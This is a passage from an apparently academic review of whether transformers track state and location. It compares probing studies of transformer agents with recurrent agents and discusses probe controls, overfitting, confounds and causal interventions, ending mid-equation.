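A transformer can combine updates before applying them to any state. Suppose the turning agent's actions are forward, left, forward, forward. The first pair amounts to "one tile ahead, then face left", and the second to "two tiles ahead". Each summary is relative to the agent's heading when the pair began, so the model can compute both at the same time without knowing where the agent was. Joining them gives "one tile ahead, two tiles to the left, facing left". Each further layer can double the number of actions a summary covers, so 10 rounds of joining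 are enough for 1,024 actions.

Until the last round, the vector at the current token represents only a recent stretch of the route. A decoder trained on that vector to predict displacement from the starting point would do badly, even though the model has already done much of the computation needed to find that displacement.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out how many layers this takes in a design closer to a standard transformer. For any rule with finitely many states, they prove that a transformer with $d$ layers can process at least

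$$n = 2^{(d-9)/4} + 1$$

tokens, counting an end marker. Four more layers double the length. The formula gives about 55 tokens for a model with 32 layers and about 220,000 for one with 80. (The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as large.) These are guarantees for the hardest rules, and many others need much less. Liu and colleagues show that for a large class of rules, the number of layers does not have to grow with the length at all. Keeping track of a heading belongs to this class, but keeping track of five objects that someone keeps rearranging does not, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

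Mozer and colleagues object that the logarithmic result shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal do, however, report a training experiment. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the furthest token $n$ at which the best model of each depth was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

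$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.93, so in practice each doubling of the length took about five more layers. On this line, 24 layers reach about 310 rearrangements. That is far more than the 24 updates that a strictly step-by-step method would allow, but far short of a ForageWorld episode. Making the network wider helped very little. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens.

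Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a similar task. They fine-tuned language models, mainly a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order. They then fitted a linear decoder at each layer to predict this order from the residual stream at the same token.

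The decoder's accuracy at each layer can help show which method a model uses. If the model updates the order step by step, layer $l$ should contain the correct order for about the first $l$ tokens, and accuracy should rise by the same amount with each layer. If the model joins longer and longer stretches, layer $l$ should contain the correct order for about the first $2^l$ tokens. In a sequence of 100 tokens, five layers would cover about 5 tokens with the step-by-step method and 32 with the joining method, which would cover all 100 by layer seven. Li and colleagues found the roughly exponential rise expected from joining, and no evidence of step-by-step updating in any of their models.

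They confirmed the result by intervening on the network. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model on the altered sequence, and restored the original vectors at one layer for all tokens up to a chosen point to test whether those vectors still affected the final answer. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, because the information had already moved to later tokens.

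The models learned different methods. Some first computed whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which roughly halves the possibilities, and then used joining to find the rest. Others used joining alone. A linear decoder could read the odd-or-even property from early layers in the first group, but only from the final layer, or not at all, in the second. Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of the training examples. Two models with the same architecture can therefore perform the same task but differ in what a linear decoder finds.

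These experiments are better evidence about what transformers can learn than about language-model agents. Both training studies required the model to output the correct state at every token, much as the location loss in ForageWorld trained the recurrent agent to report its location. Ordinary training on text does not require this, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to track situations described in words.

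The shortcuts also tend to be fragile. Li and colleagues' models were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Liu and colleagues also found that learned shortcuts generalised poorly to new lengths, and that recurrent networks did better than transformers when training gave the correct state less often. If an episode runs longer than anything in training, decoding may fail late in it because the model itself no longer tracks the state correctly.

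### Beliefs about a hidden state

So far each input has determined the new state exactly. An agent that sees only part of its environment often can't be sure of the state, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities together are called a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token represents belief states.

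They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the process but sees only the tokens can update a belief exactly. Let $\eta$ be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

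$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The top line weights each hidden state by how well it explains the token. The bottom line, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This update again has the recurrent form, because it computes the new belief from the old belief and the new token.

One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared in the predictions, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all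 the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern on the data.

Mess3 is close to the ideal case for an experimenter. At every token, one fixed-size vector in a known layer contains a summary of everything in the past that matters for the future, and a linear decoder can recover it. The methods used on recurrent networks would work almost unchanged. Yet the model can't have produced this summary by passing it from token to token for long, because it had four layers, which by the depth argument allows only about four updates. A vector can therefore contain the same information as a recurrent hidden state without being produced by a recurrent update.

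The result was different for a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, before starting again. An observer who starts in the middle has to work out which bits are random, and 36 different beliefs can arise. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from the final residual stream, but they could after joining the residual streams of all the layers into one long vector. The distances between the decoded beliefs then closely matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$).

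Their explanation is that several of these beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so the model can drop the difference before that layer. The model could drop information about location in the same way. If an agent would go north from either of two places, the final vector before the word "north" doesn't have to distinguish them, even if vectors in earlier layers did.

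In an earlier online post with the same title, Shai (2024) cautions that the tests covered only small processes, and that natural language is far more complicated. Shai also notes that the experiments checked whether the beliefs were present, but not whether the model moves from one to the next according to the equation.

### Choosing layers, tokens and time steps

An experimenter who wants to decode location from a transformer agent can't know in advance where in the model to look, because that depends on which of these methods the model uses.

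Researchers usually handle the uncertainty about which layer holds the state by fitting a separate decoder at each one. Scoring each decoder separately on early and late parts of the episode also helps. If the model tracks location by joining stretches of the route, a middle layer may contain the correct location for the first 30 moves and only a recent displacement after that. A single average over the episode would make this look like a weak code for location throughout. A more direct test for joining is to decode the displacement over the last 2, 4 or 8 moves, which should become readable at successively later layers.

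Joining the activations from all the layers, as Shai and colleagues did, avoids having to choose a layer. But in GPT-2 small, each row of the table then has 9,216 numbers, 18 times as many as in ForageWorld, which gives the decoder many more ways to fit noise. Decoding from all the layers together also cannot show which layer the location came from.

The last token before the action is a sensible place to start. The model computes the probabilities of the possible actions there, so whatever influences the choice must have reached that token by some layer. But it may have arrived only as a preference for one action, with the location represented only at earlier tokens or never computed. In the turning agent example, if no decoder finds the location at the last token, decoders for heading at the earlier "forward" tokens could still reveal that the model is computing the parts needed to work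 out the location.

If each environment step produces 40 tokens, a table with one row per token repeats each true location 40 times. It is safer to keep one row per step, always taken from the same kind of token, and to count offsets in steps. Averaging over the 40 tokens also gives one row per step, but if only one token's vector contains the location, the average dilutes it with 39 that don't.

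A longer description of the surroundings adds entries to the cache, but it doesn't add layers for updating a state step by step. Tokens that the model writes itself add depth, because each one brings a little information from the last layer back to the first. An agent that reasons in writing between moves may therefore keep its location in the text, while the same model has to work out the location within its layers when it outputs only actions. A decoder fitted to one of these agents may well fail on the other, even though their weights are identical.

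## Has location been decoded from transformers?

Researchers have decoded location from transformers several times. But in the one detailed study of a large language model acting as an agent, the prompt showed the agent's location before every move. The studies in which a transformer had to work out the location itself used small models trained for that purpose.

### A language model that sees the whole grid

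In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model steered an agent to a goal through square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, ranging from open rooms to mazes. Before each move, the prompt showed the current grid as text, with one token per cell: A for the agent, G for the goal, and other symbols for walls and open cells. The model reasoned in writing, then chose to go up, down, left or right.

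The researchers read the residual stream at three tokens between the prompt and the reasoning: a marker that ends the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". The same three tokens appear again between the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers could compare the residual stream before and after the reasoning. None of these tokens represents a grid cell, so any information they carry about the grid must have reached them through attention. The researchers read layers 7, 15 and 23, where each token has a vector of 2,880 numbers.

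The ForageWorld decoder predicted two coordinates. This decoder took the activations and the coordinates of a single cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (the area beyond the edge of a smaller grid). Running it on every cell produces a map. The main version, a small two-layer neural network, classified about 70% of cells correctly using activations from layer 15, taken before the reasoning, with a best result of 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear decoder reached 39.1% on the same grids.

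The decoder labelled the agent's true cell as "agent" in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on grid size, and the goal's true cell as "goal" in 83% to 99%. These figures, called recall, overstate the decoder's accuracy because they don't count the neighbouring cells to which it wrongly gave the same labels. A decoder that labels a block of nine cells around the agent as "agent" has perfect recall, but eight of its nine labels are wrong. The training data probably encouraged these errors, because the agent occupies only one cell per grid and the researchers repeated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common.

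A better measure of location uses only the cell judged most likely to contain the agent. On average, that cell was less than two steps from the true one, even in 15-by-15 grids. If the agent were equally likely to be anywhere inside the outer walls of such a grid, always guessing the centre would miss by about 6.5 steps on average. The three tokens therefore contained the agent's approximate location, but much less information about the walls.

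Arghal and colleagues conclude from the linear decoder's poor score that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But as they describe it, their linear decoder could not have drawn an accurate map from any encoding. It gives each class $c$ the score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot a + u_c x + v_c y + b_c$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations, $x$ and $y$ are the cell's coordinates, and the other symbols are learned weights. The vector $a$ is the same for every cell of a grid, so the first term adds the same amount to a class's score everywhere. Within one grid, the scores can then only rise or fall steadily in a fixed direction, and the decoder can only cut the map along straight lines into at most five regions, one per class. It cannot mark one agent cell with open cells on all sides, even if two of the numbers in $a$ are exactly the agent's coordinates.

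A linear regression from the activations to the agent's coordinates, as in ForageWorld, would be a fairer test. The researchers did run a linear regression for the number of steps from the agent to the goal, and it did no worse than the nonlinear decoder (linear $R^2$ of 0.42 against nonlinear 0.40 before the reasoning, and 0.47 against 0.36 after).

### After the reasoning

The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, and the agent and the goal both became harder to find. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its activations as it shifts from representing the grid to choosing a move. Just before the answer, a preference for one action is more useful than a map. But they measured the drop only at the tokens whose activations they read. The grid's own tokens are still in the key-value cache, and the written reasoning may mention the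 location in words.

To test for such a preference, the researchers trained another decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its earlier guesses to extend a path. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Even 66.5% is low, because the choice of action is practically settled after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues note that the model then gives nearly all its probability to a single action. Either the three tokens contain only part of the information that determines the choice, or 3,000 training examples were too few for the decoder to learn to extract all of it.

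For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning did better. The decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since an agent crossing an open room often repeats the same move. As in ForageWorld, a decoder could also predict several moves without finding any plan, in this case by working out a route from the current location and the location of the goal. The researchers argue against this explanation because a larger decoder, which should be better at working out a route, did not do consistently better. But a larger decoder can also overfit 3,000 examples more easily.

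### Do the decoded maps explain the moves?

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the true grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map, which the researchers take as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. But slightly more of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the true grid, so some of the decoded map's errors probably come from the decoder rather than the model.

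They also copied activations from one run into another, using pairs of grids that differed in the location of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying activations at a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 runs. Copying them at all layers together did change the move, whether at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

In a recurrent agent, replacing the hidden state replaces everything the network has carried forward. In the transformer, the keys and values at layers below the altered one still encode the original grid, and later tokens can attend to them. This probably explains why changing one layer was not enough, though the experiment did not test it directly.

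### Why the whole grid was visible

The prompt marked the agent's location before every move, so GPT-OSS-20B never had to track it. The study therefore tests how a transformer represents a map given in its prompt, whereas the ForageWorld agent had to keep track of its location from its own movements.

Arghal and colleagues made the whole grid visible so that they could calculate the best move in every situation and rule out poor memory or poor exploration as the cause of a mistake. They had also tried a version in which fog covered each cell until the agent came within sight of it. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and entered dead ends it had already seen, even when the researchers raised its reasoning effort or showed it its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model from 2025, made the same mistakes except for walking into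 walls. Newer models may do better. But the foggy grid also marked the agent with an A, so decoding from that version would not have tested memory for location either.

### Transformers that have to work out the location

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small on a million random walks through 4-by-4 grids. A walk looks like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where each two-letter name stands for a cell. The input included no map or coordinates, and every walk had new names, so the model could not memorise where a name belongs. If a walk goes east, south, west and north, the model has to combine all four directions to predict that the next name is the first one again.

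A linear decoder could recover a cell's coordinates from the vector at its name, with an $R^2$ that levelled off at about 0.93 in layer 8. To test when the model no longer depends on the directions, the researchers set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. The model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers, but made no errors at layer 8 or later. By then, the information from the directions had moved to other tokens.

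Baumgartner and colleagues call the result a self-sufficient map. The map may still be spread over many tokens, because the vectors at all the earlier cell names stayed in place. The experiment does not show that the model had gathered everything it needed into one vector, as a recurrent network must.

The result also depended on the training task. When the researchers trained the same architecture to produce shortest paths, the clear map did not appear, and the model still relied on the direction tokens through all 12 layers. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a related effect from decoding coordinates at each step of the routes that a language model wrote. A linear decoder did much worse on a model trained on shortest paths, for which a nonlinear decoder worked better.

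Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, study a setup closer to an agent with limited sight. They trained a three-layer transformer to find a hidden reward in 5-by-5 grids. Its input was a list of past steps from an exploratory walk, each with an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward, followed by the agent's current observation. The model had to output the best action. Each observation was a list of ten random numbers that changed with every environment, so the model could only work out where an observation belonged from the recorded steps. In the main experiment, neighbouring cells had similar observations, which made locating them easier, but the results were much the same without this similarity.

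When the model received 250 past steps as input, a linear decoder could locate the current cell from the vector at the last token. In environments new to the model, the decoder's errors in the two coordinates added up to less than one cell by the second layer. Always guessing the centre of the grid would give an error of 2.4 cells.

Fang and Rajan could also decode location from the tokens of past steps, each of which contained the agent's location at that step. A recurrent agent has one current hidden state, but this transformer had about 250 vectors that each contained a location, and only the last contained the agent's present location. An experimenter who reads the wrong token may accurately decode where the agent was at an earlier step instead of where it is now.

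The model receives the current observation as a separate query and finds its place among the recorded steps, which is more like recognising a landmark than path integration. So the task also did not require the model to update the location move by move.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from the routes the models generated that they were far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the model trained on random walks, even though that model navigates unreliably. The model may therefore have trouble locating itself on the map or using the map to choose a turn.

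### What a recurrent position encoding adds

The closest match between a transformer and recordings from the brain comes from a modified transformer. In *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) trained it to predict what an agent will see next. The agent might see a cat, go north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, then go west. A model that has learned how space works can predict that the agent will see the cat again, even if the agent has never gone west from the pig.

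The main change was to the positional encoding. Whittington and colleagues replaced the usual signal for token position with a vector $e_t$ that changes with the agent's action:

$$e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_t W_a)$$

Here $W_a$ is a learned matrix for action $a$, and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to the result. After moves north, east, south and west, the matrices can return the vector to its starting value, so the encoding now represents location instead of token position.

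The model's attention is also restricted so that queries and keys depend only on this encoding, while values depend only on what the agent saw. The model therefore attends to earlier moments with a similar encoding, when the agent was in the same place, and retrieves what the agent saw then.

After training the model on many environments with the same grid structure but different objects, the researchers plotted each unit's average activity at every location. Some units in the encoding were active at regularly spaced locations, like grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Others were active in stripes, like band cells in the same region. Each attention weight on a stored memory, treated as a neuron, was active around one place, like place cells in the hippocampus. This last resemblance is less surprising, because the design gives a memory a high weight only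 when the current location resembles the one where the model stored it.

Whittington and colleagues did not fit a decoder, so their study has no decoding accuracy to compare with the other studies. The vector $e_t$ in their model has a fixed size and changes once per step, which makes it a hidden state in the sense used for recurrent networks. It tracks the agent's location, while attention only looks up what the agent saw there. The grid-like activity appeared in this recurrent part, so the study gives no reason to expect the same activity in a standard language model, which has no such part.

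Transformers can sometimes track location without working step by step. *MapFormer* (2025) describes transformers that turn each input into an angle, add up the angles over the sequence, and rotate the queries and keys by the total. Current language models use a similar rotary encoding, but their angles depend on token position rather than an agent's actions. Because the totals are sums, they can all be computed in parallel. An experimenter would still have one designated quantity to read at each step.

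### Position within a line of text

A large language model can track a position that its input does not state, at least when the position is in a text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains. Tokens vary in length and the model receives only their identities, so it must have learned the length of each token and must add up the lengths since the last line break.

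A linear decoder predicted the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The researchers also averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions, rather than a straight line along one direction. The researchers then used a separate network to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of 10 million. Ten of these features responded to the count, each over a limited range, much as a place cell responds to one part of a room. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

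The model uses this representation. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count. Removing the relevant dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break.

This is among the best evidence that a large language model maintains a running quantity that an experimenter can decode at every token. It is also an easy case for a transformer, because the count is a sum and many attention heads can each compute part of it. Gurnee and colleagues think their results may be so clear because the model is very good at this task, which is common in its training text. Tracking an agent in a maze is much less common in that text.

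T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the decoding on open-weight models, using lines of 150 characters. The best $R^2$ was 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B, at layer 11, and 0.852 for Qwen3-8B, at layer 5. It was only 0.363 for GPT-2, which also rarely predicted line breaks correctly. None of the seven models had its best result in the first two layers. Because the best layer differs between models, an experimenter has to search for it in each one.

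### Comparing the cases

| Study and model | What the researchers looked for | Was the answer in the input? | Layer and token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues: GPT-OSS-20B | Contents of every cell, including the agent's | Yes, before every move | Layer 15, three tokens before the reasoning | About 70% of cells correct; agent within 2 steps on average |
| Baumgartner and colleagues: GPT-2 small, trained on random walks | Coordinates of a cell | No, only names and directions | Layer 8, at the cell's name | $R^2$ about 0.93 |
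| Fang and Rajan: transformer with three layers | Coordinates of the current cell | No, only observations and past steps | Layer 2, last token | Total error below 1 cell |
| Whittington and colleagues: transformer with recurrent encoding | Activity of units at each location | No, only observations and actions | Positional encoding and attention weights | Grid-like, band-like and place-like activity; no decoder |
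| Gurnee and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Characters since the last line break | No, only tokens | After layer 1, every token | $R^2$ of 0.985 |

The scores can't be used to rank the architectures or the models. An $R^2$ of 0.93 in a grid of 16 cells isn't comparable to an error of about 10 tiles in ForageWorld, which has 9,216 tiles. The tasks also differ in how much the model must remember.

A fair comparison would require decoding location from a recurrent agent and a transformer agent trained on the same task, with the same rewards and auxiliary losses. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, and none seems to have decoded location from a large language model acting in an environment that hides it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares recurrent and transformer memory in agents that receive incomplete observations, but only on performance.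 The gated recurrent unit did best, and the researchers could not train the transformers stably at the scale they used.

ForageWorld would suit a comparison between recurrent networks and transformers because its agents have to track their location without seeing it. Researchers could replace the recurrent layer with a small transformer and train both versions with and without the location loss.

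## What does a successful decoder show?

Suppose a linear decoder recovers an agent's past location equally well from a recurrent network and from a transformer. The same score supports a different conclusion for each network, because they store the past differently.

### Memory or lookup

Suppose a decoder uses a recurrent network's activity at step 600 to recover where the agent was at step 500. If the agent's current view doesn't reveal that position, the network must have carried the information through 100 updates of its hidden state, so the decoder has found a memory. If the decoder fails, forgetting is a natural first explanation, because information missing from the hidden state at step 600 is lost unless the environment supplies it again. The hidden state may also still contain the position in a form the decoder can't read.

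In a transformer, attention at step 600 can fetch the location directly from the tokens of step 500. Successful decoding then shows that the location reached the token at step 600, but not that the model kept track of it in between. An experimenter could test this by blocking attention from the tokens of step 600 to those of step 500. If the decoder still works, other tokens must have held the location, or enough information to work it out.

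A decoder's failure at one token shows even less. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, handles text about numbered boxes whose contents change. The researchers fitted a separate decoder for each of 100 objects and found no layer at which the final token's vector contained the contents of all the boxes. The model gathered a box's contents only after the phrase that asked about that box. Someone who looked for a summary of the boxes before the question might have concluded that the model had lost this information, although it could still retrieve what it needed from earlier tokens.

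A drop in decoding accuracy from one layer to the next is also ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear decoders that can classify statements as true or false using vectors from a language model's early and middle layers. In later layers, this information is either lost or no longer in a form that a linear decoder can use. Even if it is lost there, the model can still use the vectors from the layers where it was present when processing later tokens.

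If the episode fits within the model's context window, anything that can be worked out from the text is in principle available through the cache. Asking whether a transformer "contains" the agent's location is therefore less useful than asking whether it has worked out the location, at which token, and whether the location affects what it does.

### When the decoder does the work

A flexible decoder may compute a variable that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained decoders to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the word's vector from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so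 a decoder could succeed only by memorising them word by word.

| Decoder | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The decoder with 1,000 hidden units was no better than the linear one on the real task, but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the memorisation task. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear decoder was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

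Not everyone accepts selectivity as a guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that a more complex decoder is less likely to miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the decoder. Both objections are reasonable, but the control still gives useful reason for caution when a nonlinear decoder narrowly beats a linear one.

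A comparable control for a decoder that predicts coordinates would give each tile in the arena the coordinates of another tile chosen at random. A decoder that memorises which activations go with which tile could learn the scrambled coordinates almost as well as the real ones, but a linear decoder that relies on neighbouring tiles having similar activations could not.

This control would miss a decoder that does the computation itself. Suppose an experimenter joins the vectors of the four move tokens from the earlier agent, which moved +1, +1, −1, +1 along a line, into one long input. Even a linear decoder can add up the moves and output 2, although the model may never have done so. The decoder would fail on a scrambled line and therefore look selective. Hewitt and Liang explain that researchers usually limit a decoder's input to one or two vectors to keep it simple. A further check is to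 fit the same decoder to the raw record of moves. If it does just as well, the model need not have computed anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network with one that has the same architecture but random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, with random weights. A simple decoder could still predict whether the sentences were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy, plausibly because different words still produce different vectors in a random network. The tokens that name an agent's moves would also remain distinguishable in an untrained transformer, so some of a location decoder's success could come from them. Wijmans and colleagues used this kind of baseline for the floor plans of their blind agents.

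### More columns than rows

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers per token. Joining all the layers gives 655,360 numbers per token, compared with 512 in ForageWorld.

Suppose the recording has 10,000 steps, and the locations are replaced with random noise. An ordinary linear regression on 512 columns would still explain about 5% of the variance in its training data, since 512 is about 5% of 10,000. With 655,360 columns, it would fit the noise perfectly, because it has far more weights than steps. Testing on held-out data would reveal the overfitting but not fix it, because many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and that data alone can't determine which of them will work on new steps.

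The ridge penalty helps, but the formula used for ForageWorld inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every feature, which would now have about 430 billion entries. An equivalent formula is

$$A^{\top} = H^{\top}(HH^{\top} + \alpha I)^{-1} Y$$

This one instead inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every time step. It needs much less computation here, but the matrix grows with the length of the recording. Berg avoided this growth by choosing ridge regression.

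Reading one layer at a time reduces the number of columns to 8,192, slightly below the 10,000 steps in the example. But the steps are not independent. If the agent takes about 50 steps to reach a substantially different place, the recording contains only about 200 separate samples of its location.

### Slow signals and elapsed time

Two quantities that both change slowly will often be correlated over a single recording, even if they are unrelated. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, measured how much this can mislead neuroscientists. They examined claims that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent how much reward an animal expects from each possible action.

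They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, then paired them with expected rewards from unrelated simulations of learning. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as representing the value of an action, when about 10% would be expected by chance. It also classified 23% of neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as representing values from these simulations. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't fix this, because the test treats every trial as independent evidence, so weaker correlations count as significant when there are more trials.

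Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein addressed this by also comparing each neuron's activity with values from other sessions. A neuron passes only if its activity is more strongly related to the values from its own session than to nearly all the others. In recordings from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also misses more genuine value neurons. It detected 29% of them in simulations, compared with 42% for the standard test, but this loss is too small to explain the drop in the real recordings.

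The same approach works for an agent. The experimenter pairs the activations at each step of one episode with the location at the same step of another, then fits and tests a decoder on these mismatched pairs. A decoder's score on the correctly paired data is evidence that the activations represent the location in their own episode only if it is above the range of scores from the mismatched pairs.

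Comparing real pairs with mismatched ones also controls for elapsed time, because a decoder that relies on elapsed time would do about as well on both. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observed that their agents explore a new arena in loops that gradually widen around the starting point, so early in an episode the step number alone gives some indication of how far away the agent is. For language models, *LARFT* (2026) reports that a running count of the text's length can be decoded from as early as layer 2. A simpler baseline is to predict location from token position alone.

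ForageWorld's chronological split causes another difficulty with transformers, because every token in the last quarter of an episode has a higher position than any in the first three quarters. If position shifts the activations, the decoder has to work outside its training range and may fail even though the activations contain the location. Holding out whole episodes avoids this, but then the decoder can rely on any route the agent tends to repeat, so the mismatched pairs become more important.

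### The best of many decoders

An experimenter who doesn't know where to look in an 80-layer model might fit a decoder at every layer and at each of 40 tokens per step, or 3,200 decoders in all. If none of the vectors contained the location, about 160 decoders would still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

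Correcting for the number of tests deals with false positives, but the highest of 3,200 scores will still tend to be too high because it is partly luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which decodes whether an answer is correct, uses a standard solution. It fits a decoder at each layer, chooses the best layer on a development set, and reports that layer's score on a separate test set. For an agent, the training, development and test sets should come from different episodes. The experimenter should also choose the token, the time offset and the strength of the ridge penalty before looking at the test set.

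### Changing the decoded location

A decoder can pass all these checks and still find information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computations never access. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

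For a linear decoder $f(h) = Ah + b$, the smallest change to the activations that moves the decoded location by $\delta$ is

$$v = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}\delta$$

Because $Av = \delta$, adding $v$ to $h$ shifts the decoder's output by exactly the intended amount. Suppose an agent is 10 tiles east of a food patch and walking west towards it. If the agent uses this code to navigate, adding the vector that moves its decoded location 20 tiles west should make it turn around and walk east. A random vector of the same length should not have this effect. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers already use directions found by probes to steer language models.

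If an experimenter changes the vectors from which a location was decoded and the transformer agent's behaviour stays the same, the model may not use that location, or it may have recovered it from vectors that weren't changed. The second explanation is probably right for the experiment in which Arghal and colleagues changed single layers of GPT-OSS-20B. To show convincingly that a model doesn't use the information, an experimenter would have to change every copy available to later tokens.

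Changing a decoded variable and seeing the predicted change in behaviour is stronger evidence than decoding alone. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, the model's line breaks changed as predicted. But a change in behaviour can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which altering part of an activation affected the output through a pathway the model was not otherwise using. A specific prediction, such as which way an agent will turn, is less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that performance will drop.

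### Accurate predictions without the expected world model

A causal test shows whether a model uses a representation in the task being tested. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model would apply the same understanding to new tasks.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns, predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

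In a larger version of the experiment, they searched for a formula that described the model's predictions of the strength of the force. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

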